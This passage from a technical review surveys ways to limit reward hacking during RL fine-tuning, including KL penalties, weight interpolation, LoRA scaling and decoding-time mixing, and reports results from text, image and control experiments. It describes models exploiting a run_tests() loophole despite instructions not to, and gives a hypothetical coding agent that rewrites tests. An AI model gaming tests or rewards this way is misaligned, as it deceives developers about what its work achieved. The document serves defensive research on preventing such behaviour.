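Here $\chi^2$ compares the two occupancy measures. If the right-hand side is positive, the true reward must have improved. The bound also gives a penalty weight, $\sigma_{\text{proxy}}\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, which *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses in its account of the method. Using this weight requires an estimate of $\rho$, and therefore some measurements of the true reward on the reference model's behavior.

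A simulation of insulin dosing shows why occupancy can matter. The proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A model that gives slightly less insulin than the reference model stays close to it at each step, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) in three of the test settings, each at the penalty weight that worked best. The chat column uses a large reward model as the true reward.

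| Training | Insulin dosing (thousands) | Traffic control (thousands) | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −72.6 | −2.28 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −599.0 | −57.38 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −73.4 | −1.33 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −74.8 | −1.29 | 16.94 |
| KL on occupancy | −48.9 | −1.25 | – |
| Chi-squared on occupancy | −47.6 | −1.15 | – |

In insulin dosing, nearly all of the benefit comes from penalizing occupancy, and the choice between KL and chi-squared hardly matters. In chat, an occupancy penalty is the same as an ordinary one, because the episode ends after a single answer. There the ordinary KL penalty prevented a large loss and beat the reference model, a supervised fine-tuned checkpoint, by 0.44, compared with 0.57 for chi-squared. It also did well in traffic control. These conditions are favorable, since Laidlaw and colleagues chose each penalty's weight using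 the true reward it produced, which a developer usually can't do. Occupancy penalties are also harder to implement, because they need an extra network, trained alongside the model, to estimate the divergence.

### Results in code and images

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* tests the penalty directly on a discrete exploit, training Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems with the same run_tests() loophole that Wong and colleagues used. Without a penalty, the model hacked in 41.8% to 54.7% of its answers, depending on the system prompt, including 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to. With a KL penalty of weight 0.05, the rate was 0.0% under all four prompts. But under the training prompt, accuracy rose from 38.0% to only 40.7%, compared with 45.4% without the penalty, so the penalty removed nearly two-thirds of the gain. The accuracy figures are noisy (the standard deviation without a penalty is 6.3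 points), so the size of this loss is much less certain than the drop in hacking.

The formula for the optimum doesn't explain a hacking rate of zero. At a weight of 0.05, a reward of 1 would multiply an exploit's odds relative to a failing answer by about $e^{20}$. This calculation is rough, because the training algorithm rescales rewards, but the margin is very large. More likely, the penalty slowed learning so much that the model never found the exploit, and a longer run might still find it. In all ten runs by Wong and colleagues, the model learned the exploit despite a KL penalty, so having some penalty is not enough to prevent hacking.

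*The Persona Hierarchy Model* also introduces a variant that did better. Training used a system prompt describing a programmer, while the KL penalty, again with weight 0.05, applied only to answers the model gave without a system prompt. Hacking was at most 0.2% under every prompt, and accuracy under the training prompt was 44.2%, so most of the gain remained. The objective doesn't directly penalize hacking under the training prompt. The suggested explanation is that the penalty makes the model less likely to try the exploit anywhere, so RL has fewer chances to reinforce it. The result is promising, but it comes from one 4-billion-parameter model and one loophole.

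For images, GARDO keeps the KL penalty but applies it to only about 10% of samples. It ranks the images in each batch by the proxy reward and by two other reward models, then penalizes those that rank much higher under the proxy than under the other two. It also occasionally replaces the reference model with the current model, as Ackermann and colleagues did, and gives extra credit to good images that differ from the rest of their group. To test GARDO, He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 2,000 steps on GenEval, which scores how well images follow prompts about objects, counts and positions. They did not use the preference models HPSv3 and PickScore in training.

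| Training | GenEval (proxy) | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 22.06 | 15.91 |
| KL penalty, weight 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the diversity credit | 0.95 | 8.61 | 22.10 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 24.95 |

The run with the plain KL penalty gained 18 points on the proxy, kept the reference model's diversity, and scored higher than the reference model on both preference models. GARDO reached a much higher proxy reward, but its preference scores ended slightly below the reference model's. Its diversity score is less impressive than it looks, because GARDO's training directly rewards distance between image features. Which method is better depends on how much the extra accuracy on prompts matters. The table has no earlier checkpoints from the unpenalized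 run, so we can't tell whether stopping that run at a GenEval score of 0.81 would have worked as well as the penalty.

Moving the reference model during training can weaken the KL penalty. If training reaches the optimum and then resets the reference model to it, the next optimum multiplies in another factor of $\exp(r/\beta)$, so $k$ rounds give the same result as a single run with weight $\beta/k$. An exploit that has become common by the time of a reset also becomes part of the reference model, and the penalty then discourages training from removing it.

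*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses a gentler version that penalizes divergence from both the original reference model and the current model. This amounts to a single penalty for diverging from a geometric mixture of the two. On a helpfulness task, the trained model won 88.4% of comparisons with the original model, against 80.9% for standard training with a KL penalty. If run to convergence, this training would reach the optimum of an ordinary KL penalty with a smaller weight, so the benefit probably comes from easier optimization along the way. Another language model judged the comparisons, which did not test for any particular exploit.

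### Choosing the weight

Changing $\beta$ means retraining, so a bad choice wastes a training run. Some implementations adjust $\beta$ during training to hold the KL divergence near a target, but then they have to choose the target. In the analysis by Huang and colleagues, the best weight depends on quantities nobody knows in advance, and they say it is unclear how to choose it from data. Before turning to a hard limit, Cohen and colleagues tried an ordinary per-token penalty and could not find a weight that worked. Once the model found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty was too small to matter, and a penalty large enough to prevent this also stopped the model from learning anything.

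A weak reference model makes the KL weight harder to choose, because a weight high enough to keep exploits rare also keeps unfamiliar skills rare. In GARDO's counting experiment, the reference model drew the right number of objects 28% of the time. After 2,000 training steps, accuracy was 41% with a KL weight of 0.04, 56% with 0.01, and 77% with no penalty. When the prompts asked for ten objects, more than any training prompt had, accuracy was 9% with a weight of 0.04, 27% with 0.01, and 28% with no penalty.

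Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, accept that a KL penalty can work when the reference model is already good, but they study tasks where no such model exists. They have people compare the reference model's behavior with that of a model trained on the proxy reward, and use those preferences to train a correction to the reward. The reference model only has to be good enough for the comparison to show what is wrong with the exploit, and the optimized model can move far from the reference model.

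## Averaging the weights of the two models

Weight interpolation starts from a finished optimized model and moves its parameters part of the way back to the reference model's. To choose $\alpha$, the optimized model's share of the average, the developer builds several interpolated models, say at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. The developer then generates answers with each on held-out prompts and keeps the model with the highest true reward. The comparison should include earlier checkpoints from the optimized model's training run. Without a measurement of the true reward, choosing $\alpha$ is as much guesswork as choosing $\beta$, though correcting a wrong guess takes much less compute.

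### Why averaging works at all

A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so the average of two good networks could easily be useless. It usually is if the two started from different random weights, because a network's hidden units can be reordered without changing what it computes, and nothing makes two separate runs put the same feature in the same place. Copies fine-tuned from one model keep its arrangement of units, and performance often stays high all along the straight line between their weights, a pattern researchers call *linear mode connectivity*.

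When the weights change only a little, the logits, which are the raw scores that a language model turns into token probabilities, change roughly in proportion. A model halfway between the two therefore has logits about halfway between theirs, and averaging logits gives exactly the geometric mixture defined earlier. Weight interpolation is then an approximation to mixing the two models' predictions that takes little compute. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) points out that averaging the weights and averaging the outputs are exactly equivalent if fine-tuning changes only a classifier's last linear layer.

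The approximation gets worse as the models' weights move apart. Long training at a high learning rate can take the optimized model out of the region where linear interpolation works, and the interpolated models may then be worse than either endpoint. No formula gives the distance at which this happens, so a sweep over $\alpha$ also tests whether interpolation works for this pair of models. A pretrained base is usually a riskier endpoint than a supervised fine-tuned checkpoint, because it is further from the optimized model and may not follow the chat format. The two models also need identical architectures, and tokens that developers added during fine-tuning have no counterpart in the older model.

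Interpolation also has a built-in advantage on plots of reward against KL divergence. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses the standard approximation for a small weight change $\delta$:

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top F \delta$$

Here $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the model's output distribution is to small changes in each direction in weight space. Replacing $\delta$ with $\alpha\delta$ multiplies the KL divergence by $\alpha^2$. If the reward gain is roughly proportional to $\alpha$, the halfway model keeps half the gain with a quarter of the KL divergence. This would be true even if the reward measured nothing useful, so a favorable curve of proxy reward against KL divergence is not evidence that interpolation reduces hacking.

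### From WiSE-FT to WARP

The method began as a way to make image classifiers more robust. Fine-tuning a general-purpose classifier on data from one application raises its accuracy on similar data but often lowers it on unusual data. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* introduced WiSE-FT, which interpolates between the classifier's weights before and after fine-tuning. Accuracy stayed high along the line between the two sets of weights, and some interpolated models kept the gain on similar data while beating the fine-tuned model on unusual data.

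*Rewarded soups* (2023) fine-tunes one model per reward from the same starting point, then averages their weights in whatever proportion a user wants. Averaging sometimes did better than training a single model on a weighted sum of the rewards. The suggested explanation is that averaging also smooths out noise from the individual runs. All the averaged models have been optimized, so averaging them doesn't bring back the reference model, and it would not remove a flaw that all the rewards share.

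Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, interpolated between the weights of a trained model and those of its reference model, a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA after supervised fine-tuning. Starting from this reference model, they repeatedly generated 32 answers to each prompt and fine-tuned on the answer that a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse, while common-sense question answering improved and then declined. They then compared ways to keep those skills, including early stopping, penalties on weight changes, low-rank training and distillation from the reference model. Interpolation gave a better tradeoff between reward and skills than nearly all of them. In a separate experiment with PPO, it also clearly beat KL penalties with coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2.

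This is decent evidence that interpolation protects skills that the reward ignores, and those skills are part of the true reward. It doesn't show whether the answers that earned a high reward deserved it. Lin and colleagues also gave different layers different values of $\alpha$, which improved the tradeoff further. They chose these values based on how well the averaged model reproduced the optimized model's answers. If the optimized model hacks its reward, that rule would favor the layers responsible for the hack.

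*WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) combines three kinds of averaging. In the first stage, the KL penalty compares the model with a moving average of its own weights instead of the original checkpoint. After each training step, the average becomes $(1-\mu)$ times its old value plus $\mu$ times the current weights, with $\mu = 0.01$ by default. The original checkpoint's share of this average is 37% after 100 steps and below 1% after 500. In runs of 9,000 steps, the penalty therefore soon stops keeping the model close to the original checkpoint and only limits how fast the model changes.

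The second stage merges two or more models trained this way from the same start, which differ only in the order of their prompts. Writing $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ for the two runs' weight changes and $\Omega$ for the angle between them, the merged model is:

$$\theta = \theta_{\text{init}} + \frac{\sin((1-\lambda)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\delta_1 + \frac{\sin(\lambda\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\delta_2$$

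Ramé and colleagues found that the two changes are almost at right angles. A plain average of two perpendicular changes of equal length is only 0.71 times as long as either, so it moves the model back toward its starting weights. The formula above keeps the full length (at $\lambda = 0.5$, it multiplies each change by 0.71 instead of 0.5), which gave a higher reward at a slightly higher KL divergence. Merging can dilute a quirk that only one run learned, but an exploit that every run learned from the same reward model should remain.

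The third stage is ordinary interpolation back toward the starting weights. Another full round can then start from the model at $\alpha = 0.3$.

They tested this on Gemma 7B, with a supervised fine-tuned checkpoint as the reference model. With no penalty, the KL divergence reached 200 nats within about 1,000 steps. With an ordinary penalty, the reward leveled off at about −0.62 for a weight of 0.1 and about −0.46 for a weight of 0.01. With the moving average, it went higher. After merging, the interpolated models had a higher reward at each KL divergence than the checkpoints from the runs that produced them. Longer training helped even at low KL divergence, as long as $\alpha$ was then small.

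Earlier checkpoints are the right comparison, but the reward measured here is the proxy. Ramé and colleagues used their largest reward model for training, so they had no stronger one to act as a gold model, and they acknowledge that theirs can be hacked far from the reference model. Gao and colleagues had found that a KL penalty can raise the proxy reward at a given KL divergence with no measurable gain in gold score, so the higher reward here could also come without any real improvement.

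The comparisons with other models are more informative. On a scale where 0 is a tie and 1 means "better", WARP's preference score against Mixtral 8x7B was 0.13 after one round, 0.16 after two and 0.18 after three, then 0.16 and 0.17 after the fourth and fifth. A single run with the moving-average penalty scored 0.07, so merging and interpolation together seem to have produced a real improvement. But the preference score stopped rising after the third round, while the curve of proxy reward against KL divergence improved in every round. This pattern is consistent with early overoptimization, though differences of 0.01 or 0.02 could easily be noise.

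Researchers still use parts of WARP. Both *EMA Policy Gradient* and *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), which trains a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, regularize toward a moving average. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) interpolates between early and late checkpoints of supervised fine-tuning to recover the variety of the early ones. RL from the averaged model then reached higher accuracy with less data than RL from either kind of checkpoint. This averaging is done to prepare the model for RL rather than to repair it afterward. It is unclear whether any developer of a major chatbot interpolates back to the reference model before release.

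### Scaling a LoRA adapter

Image models have their own version. DRaFT is a method that trains a diffusion model by passing gradients from the reward back through the denoising steps. It leaves the original weights frozen and trains a LoRA adapter, a small set of low-rank matrices whose product is added to them. Multiplying that product by $\alpha$ gives weights of $\theta_{\text{ref}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{LoRA}}$, which is the same as weight interpolation. The developer only has to change one number when loading the model. (The factor should apply to the product of the two matrices. Applying it to each matrix would scale the change by $\alpha^2$.)

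Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, proved that under some assumptions this is equivalent to training with a penalty on weight changes. Let $f$ be the training loss, here the negative of the average proxy reward, and suppose that the optimized weights $\theta_{\text{opt}}$ minimize it. Near that minimum, the loss is approximately its lowest value plus $(\theta - \theta_{\text{opt}})^\top H (\theta - \theta_{\text{opt}})$, where $H$ describes how sharply it curves in each direction. Now add a penalty of weight $\lambda$ for leaving the reference model, using the same $H$:

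$$(\theta - \theta_{\text{opt}})^\top H (\theta - \theta_{\text{opt}}) + \lambda\,(\theta - \theta_{\text{ref}})^\top H (\theta - \theta_{\text{ref}})$$

Setting the gradient to zero gives:

$$\theta = \frac{\theta_{\text{opt}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{ref}}}{1+\lambda}$$

This is the interpolated model with $\alpha = 1/(1+\lambda)$, so $\alpha = 0.5$ corresponds to a penalty as strong as the loss itself.

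The lemma describes averaging as L2 regularization, but the penalty in its proof is largest in the directions where the loss is most sensitive, so every part of the change shrinks by the same factor. An ordinary L2 penalty penalizes equal-sized changes equally in every direction, so it mostly undoes changes that barely affect the loss and keeps those that greatly reduce it. The proof assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the quadratic approximation holds all the way back to the reference model. A model that has been hacking its reward for thousands of steps may satisfy neither condition.

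Where the assumptions hold, the interpolated model keeps $1-(1-\alpha)^2$ of the gain in proxy reward. At $\alpha = 0.5$, that is 75% of the gain with about a quarter of the KL divergence. The calculation doesn't include the true reward, so whether it peaks at some intermediate $\alpha$ has to be measured.

LoRA scaling has a clear practical advantage over a KL penalty, since each penalty weight that Jena and colleagues tried took 32 GPU-hours of training. They still regard LoRA scaling as too blunt for diffusion models because it weakens the optimized model equally at every denoising step. In their image experiments, changing the balance between the models during denoising worked better.

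### Restarting from the reference model or interpolating toward it

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on overoptimization. Developers often train in rounds, in which they collect preferences on the current model's answers, train a new reward model on them, and optimize again. The paper compares three choices of starting model for each round.

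- Restart from the reference model every time.
- Continue from the last optimized model.
- Interpolate between the last round's starting weights and its final weights.

In the second round, the third choice is to interpolate toward the reference model. Later rounds interpolate only toward an earlier interpolated model, so the distance from the reference model can build up.

The reference model was Pythia-410M after supervised fine-tuning on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of instructions. The proxy reward models had 70 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled preferences for 1,000 instructions per round. Each round ran 6,000 steps of PPO with a very light KL penalty (weight 0.0001), and every 300 steps the team scored answers to 2,000 held-out instructions. They ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for most setups.

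In the first round, the gold score collapsed and became negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. In the fourth round, with restarts from the reference model, it stayed positive at high KL divergence whichever way the team combined the preference data. Training the reward model on the data from all rounds worked best. Most of the benefit of repeating the process came by the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. In every round, the distributions of proxy and gold scores moved apart again at high KL divergence, which the average scores did not fully show.

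Neither of the other two starting points beat restarting. The models that continued from the last optimized model overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth. Interpolation did better than continuing and improved on average in every round, but it didn't catch up with restarting or recover the seeds that had overoptimized badly in the first round.

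Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to recover partly to falling entropy: a model trained for too long produces less varied answers. RL can only reinforce answers that the model produces, so even with a corrected reward model, it has few different answers to reinforce. Interpolation restores some of that variety but keeps part of the damage. Restarting removes all of the damage but also loses all of the useful progress.

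Increasing the proxy reward model from 70 million to 160 million parameters narrowed the difference. Every setup scored higher, and interpolation gained substantially. This is probably because a better proxy causes less overoptimization, so less of it carries over into the interpolated model. Wolf and colleagues suggest that with more rounds, interpolation might match or even beat restarting, but they didn't test this.

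The experiment used small models and interpolated to choose where training resumes, not to make a final model. It therefore doesn't settle whether a developer with one overoptimized model should average it with the reference model or go back to an earlier checkpoint. It does give a developer who plans to keep training a reason to stop each round before the gold score collapses, and to restart from the reference model if the score has already collapsed.

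### Interpolation inside each training step

*Slow-Fast Policy Optimization* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared interpolation directly with a KL penalty, but for a different purpose. Its method, SFPO, makes several updates on the same batch of answers to get more out of it. After a few updates, the model no longer matches the one that wrote the answers, and the updates become unreliable, so SFPO moves the weights part of the way back to where they were at the start of the step. It then makes one more update before generating new answers.

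The comparison runs used a KL penalty instead of interpolating the weights. With three updates per batch and $\alpha = 0.8$, Qwen3-4B-Base reached an average accuracy of 45.44% on math benchmarks at step 200 with interpolation and 40.64% with the penalty. With seven updates and $\alpha = 0.2$, interpolation reached 46.14%, while the penalized run collapsed after step 80 and scored zero. The comparison includes only one penalized variant per setting, so a better-chosen penalty coefficient might have avoided the collapse.

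The experiment supports interpolation as a way to keep training stable, but it isn't evidence about reward hacking, because it measured reasoning accuracy and had no known exploit. SFPO also moves the weights back only toward their values at the start of the current step, never toward the frozen reference model. Over 400 steps, the model can keep moving away from the reference model if doing so increases the reward, and an exploit that earns slightly more reward at each step can still build up.

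### Useful and hacked behavior shrink together

None of these experiments counted discrete exploits in an interpolated model, so we mostly have to infer how interpolation affects them. Interpolation scales down everything that training changed. If RL made a chatbot both more accurate and more flattering, a smaller $\alpha$ reduces both, and the result is better only if flattery falls faster than accuracy.

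If the logits change in proportion to $\alpha$, so do the log-odds of choosing an exploit. If the reference model almost never uses that exploit, moving the weights modestly back toward the reference model can make the exploit rare again. The same is true of a correct solution that the reference model almost never finds. Interpolation doesn't distinguish rare exploits from rare skills, so on hard problems a developer may lose both.

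Averaging the weights also cannot treat one part of an output differently from another. A coding agent might need the optimized model to find a bug and the reference model to decide what to do about a failing test. The same averaged weights would generate the diagnosis, the fix and any command that edits the tests.

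## Mixing the two models' predictions at every step

A geometric mixture can also be computed exactly at each token, instead of approximated by averaging weights. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, call their version DeRa. It combines the two models' logits $h$ before drawing each token:

$$h_{\text{mix}} = \lambda\, h_{\text{opt}} + (1-\lambda)\, h_{\text{ref}}$$

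The weight $\lambda$ is the optimized model's share, like $\alpha$ in weight interpolation.

Suppose the next token decides whether an answer starts an exploit. The optimized model chooses the exploit 90% of the time, and the reference model chooses it 0.1% of the time. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the mixture chooses it about 9% of the time. A plain average of the two probabilities would give 45%.

### Mixing whole outputs is equivalent to retraining

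Suppose the optimized model has reached the optimum of the KL-penalized objective with weight $\beta$. Its probabilities are then $\pi_\beta = \pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(r/\beta)/Z$, which rearranges to:

$$\exp(r/\beta) = Z\,\frac{\pi_\beta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

Training with weight $\beta/\lambda$ would instead produce probabilities proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(\lambda r/\beta)$. That exponential is the one above raised to the power $\lambda$, so:

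$$\pi_{\beta/\lambda} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}} \left(\frac{\pi_\beta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\lambda} = \pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\lambda}\, \pi_\beta^{\lambda}$$

The factor $Z^\lambda$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. Mixing whole outputs at $\lambda = 0.5$ therefore gives the same model as retraining with twice the penalty, and $\lambda = 2$ is equivalent to retraining with half the penalty. The formula no longer contains the reward, so generation doesn't require computing it.

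This assumes that training reached its optimum, which isn't true of a model trained briefly or without a penalty. The mixture is then still a KL-penalized optimum, but for the reward $\beta \log(\pi_{\text{opt}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ instead of the proxy reward. This reward reflects every accidental effect of training that made one answer more common than another with the same proxy score.

### Why mixing token by token is only approximate

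The proof is about the probabilities of complete answers, but DeRa has to choose one token at a time. To match the exact mixture, it would have to multiply each candidate token's mixed probability by a factor that depends on everything that could follow:

$$C(y_{\leq t}) = \sum_{\text{continuations } c} \pi_{\text{ref}}(c \mid x, y_{\leq t})^{1-\lambda}\; \pi_{\text{opt}}(c \mid x, y_{\leq t})^{\lambda}$$

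For $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, this factor is 1 if the two models would continue identically, and it shrinks the more they would differ. Computing it requires summing over every possible continuation, which is infeasible, so DeRa leaves it out.

The difference can be large. For example, a coding agent might start by opening either the solution file or the test file, with both models choosing each file half the time. After opening the solution file, the two models behave identically. After opening the test file, the optimized model rewrites the tests 99% of the time and the reference model 1% of the time. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the exact mixture rewrites the tests in 8% of runs, because it mostly avoids opening the test file. The step-by-step mixture opens the test file in half of runs and rewrites the tests in half of those, which is 25% of all runs.

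In general, step-by-step mixing gives too much probability to choices after which the models behave very differently. If an exploit causes most of that difference, the mixture will hack more often than a retrained model would. It can also hack less often, for example if the models differ mostly in harmless ways after opening the solution file.

### Experiments with language models

In one experiment, Liu and colleagues used a deliberately bad proxy reward. They fine-tuned the T5-small model to write summaries, then trained it with a reward that depended only on whether a summary's length was between 40 and 50. They compared mixtures made from one optimized model ($\beta = 0.1$) with models retrained at other penalty weights. The mixtures and the retrained models got similar rewards and produced similar distributions of lengths. As the length reward rose, a stronger language model judged the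 summaries from both to be worse. DeRa therefore reproduced the overoptimization seen in the retrained models, as the proof predicts.

They also trained T5-Large to summarize Reddit posts, using a learned reward model and $\beta = 0.1$, and tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 10. The judge preferred some mixtures with $\lambda$ above 1 to the optimized model, which suggested that the penalty had been too heavy, and retraining with lighter penalties confirmed this. They trained a second version directly on preference pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), and DeRa correctly indicated that its penalty had been too light. DeRa's mixtures matched the retrained models well on the judge's win rates. The match got worse as $\lambda$ rose on another measure, which was how often a model assigned a higher average log-probability to the summary people preferred than to the one they rejected.

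The most useful result comes from Zephyr-7b, a chat model trained with DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ from a supervised fine-tuned checkpoint. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions graded by GPT-4, mixtures at $\lambda = 0.5$ scored almost as well as the optimized model. Liu and colleagues inferred that a heavier penalty would lower the score only slightly, and retrained the model at $\beta = 0.2$. The retrained model scored 7.23 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.37 for the original. It solved 30.0% of grade-school math problems, while the original solved 12.7% and the reference model 36.5%. The heavier penalty therefore preserved most of the math accuracy lost in the original preference training, and DeRa let the researchers choose that penalty without a sweep of training runs.

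DeRa roughly doubles the time and memory needed to generate text. Averaging the two Zephyr models' weights avoids this increase, but the averaged models did worse on MT-Bench than the mixtures. A developer can also use the mixture only to choose a penalty weight and then retrain once, as Liu and colleagues did with Zephyr.

### Mixing in image generation

At each denoising step, a diffusion model predicts a Gaussian distribution for the slightly cleaner image. Multiplying powers of two Gaussians gives another Gaussian, so a single step can be mixed exactly. Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *DeRaDiff*, derive its variance and mean:

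$$\sigma_{\text{mix}}^2 = \left(\frac{1-\lambda}{\sigma_{\text{ref}}^2} + \frac{\lambda}{\sigma_{\text{opt}}^2}\right)^{-1} \qquad \mu_{\text{mix}} = \sigma_{\text{mix}}^2 \left(\frac{1-\lambda}{\sigma_{\text{ref}}^2}\,\mu_{\text{ref}} + \frac{\lambda}{\sigma_{\text{opt}}^2}\,\mu_{\text{opt}}\right)$$

Usually both models use the same noise schedule and so have the same variance. The formula then reduces to a weighted average of the two means, $(1-\lambda)\mu_{\text{ref}} + \lambda\mu_{\text{opt}}$, with the variance unchanged.

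*Diffusion Blend* (Cheng, Doudi et al., 2025) had derived essentially the same rule from a continuous-time description of diffusion, and its derivation shows where the approximation enters. The exact adjustment at a noisy image depends on $\log \mathbb{E}[\exp(r/\beta)]$, where the expectation is over the finished images that the reference model could still make from it. Multiplying the reward by $\lambda$ multiplies this logarithm by $\lambda$ only if the noisy image already determines the reward. The approximation should therefore be good late in denoising and worse early on, when one noisy image can still become many different finished images. It also gets worse when the penalty weight $\beta$ is very small.

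Manujith and colleagues trained SDXL, an open image generator, at six penalty weights from 500 to 10,000. They used each trained model in turn to imitate the others and scored images from 500 prompts. For $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the average error in PickScore was 0.00036, or 0.15% of the typical score. This error is large compared with the differences between most of the models, since those trained at weights of 1,000 and above all scored between 0.2308 and 0.2314, and the average error is more than half of that range.

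The model trained at a weight of 500 is a harder test because it was visibly reward hacked and scored only 0.2273. The largest error in any of the 15 comparisons was 0.0011, so mixing this model with the reference model closed at least two-thirds of the gap to each model trained with a heavier penalty. Some images from the mixture still looked different from the retrained model's images despite similar scores.

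In a separate experiment, Manujith and colleagues used mixing to repair three reward-hacked models. For each one, they chose the $\lambda$ that should imitate a healthy model trained at a weight of 2,000, then measured the distance (FID) between the mixture's images and the healthy model's.

| Penalty weight of hacked model | $\lambda$ | FID before mixing | FID after mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.125 | 72.98 | 50.71 |
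| 500 | 0.25 | 61.61 | 47.13 |
| 750 | 0.375 | 50.04 | 48.43 |

Mixing helped the two worst models and barely changed the third. The remaining distances are hard to interpret because FID is above zero even for two batches of 1,000 images from the same model, and the comparison includes neither that baseline nor the reference model's own distance. At $\lambda = 0.125$, the mixture is mostly the reference model, so much of the improvement may come from undoing the training.

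Cheng and colleagues tested their rule on Stable Diffusion v1.5, trained with ImageReward as the proxy reward on 25 prompts about colored objects. On 1,000 new prompts, the mixtures' average ImageReward closely followed the average for models retrained for each $\lambda$. This shows that mixing can imitate a change in the penalty. It doesn't show whether higher-scoring images were better, because ImageReward was also the training reward.

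Their other experiments compare mixing predictions with averaging weights. They trained one model on ImageReward and another on an aesthetic score called VILA, then combined the two equally. Mixing predictions gave an ImageReward of 0.27 and a VILA score of 0.21, while averaging weights gave −0.12 and −0.04, not far above the original model's −0.22 and −0.14. This suggests that averaging two models' weights can give very different results from averaging their predictions, but it isn't direct evidence about bringing back a reference model, because both models had been optimized.

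Mixing took 11.1 seconds per image, compared with 5.5 for a single model. Cheng and colleagues reduced this to 5.6 seconds by running only one of the two models at each denoising step, chosen at random with probability equal to its weight. The scores were nearly the same because the random choices average out over many small steps. They used this shortcut only to combine optimized models, but the argument should also hold for a reference model when $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. The argument doesn't apply to text, where choosing a model at random for each token gives a plain average of the probabilities instead of a geometric mixture. A fixed $\lambda$ keeps the models' weights the same at every denoising step, unlike the annealed mixing that Jena and colleagues preferred.

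### A cheaper choice of β, with the same frontier

A KL-penalized optimum has the highest proxy reward possible at its KL divergence, because a model with the same divergence and a higher reward would score higher on the penalized objective. Exact mixtures are themselves KL-penalized optima, so they reach this maximum but can't exceed it. An exact mixture also has the same true reward as the model that retraining would produce, since the two are the same distribution.

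A step-by-step mixture has a different distribution from an optimally retrained model, so its true reward could be higher or lower, but nothing in the method favors honest answers over exploits that earn the same reward. A mixture may also beat a particular retrained model because real training runs stop short of the optimum. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acts much like early stopping, so a developer should expect mixing to do about as well as a good earlier checkpoint.

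DeRaDiff can still save a lot of compute. Each SDXL training run took about 336 GPU-hours, so trying five penalty weights would take about 1,680 GPU-hours, while DeRaDiff needs one run plus the compute to generate test images. To choose $\lambda$, Manujith and colleagues suggest searching automatically for the value that scores highest on a reward model such as PickScore. If the same reward model were also the proxy reward in training, the search would tend to choose an overoptimized mixture.

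### Training inside the mixture

*LAPO* (Gan and Zhu, 2026) mixes the two models during training, replacing the KL penalty in GRPO with logit averaging. The mixture generates the training answers, and each update raises or lowers the mixture's probability of an answer according to its reward. One model is a frozen supervised fine-tuned checkpoint, and the other is trained starting from Qwen2.5-Instruct with 1.5, 3 or 7 billion parameters.

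With the two models weighted equally, the mixture beat GRPO with a KL penalty of 0.01 at every model size. The margin was 7% to 15% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 2% to 5% on two other benchmarks. The comparison uses only one penalty weight. LAPO also needs two models at test time, compared with one for GRPO, unless the developer later trains a single model to imitate the mixture.

Testing the two halves separately, on 200 problems per benchmark, shows where some of the gain comes from. A right answer counted as correct only if it was in the required format.

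| Benchmark and model size | Reference model | Trainable half alone | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 1.5B | 39.5% | 53.0% | 67.5% |
| MATH, 7B | 68.5% | 88.5% | 89.0% |
| MMLU, 1.5B | 40.0% | 44.0% | 42.5% |
| MMLU, 7B | 64.0% | 71.0% | 68.0% |

On MATH, the small trainable model used the required format only 63% of the time, and mixing raised this to 92%. When the trainable model already had few formatting problems, mixing helped little or lowered accuracy. The reference model is useful here because it has a skill the trainable model lacks. None of these experiments included a known exploit.

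Gan and Zhu also compared logit averaging with a plain average of probabilities. They combined the 1.5-billion-parameter model from before RL with the fine-tuned checkpoint and tried eleven mixing weights on a set of school math problems. The best logit average solved 55.6% of the problems and the best probability average solved 50.6%, compared with 39.8% for the checkpoint alone.

### Whether the trainable half can cancel the reference model

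Mixing logits during training puts no firm limit on what the mixture can learn. For any logits $h^*$ that would maximize the proxy reward, the trainable half can produce them in the mixture by learning:

$$h_{\text{train}} = \frac{h^* - (1-\lambda)\,h_{\text{ref}}}{\lambda}$$

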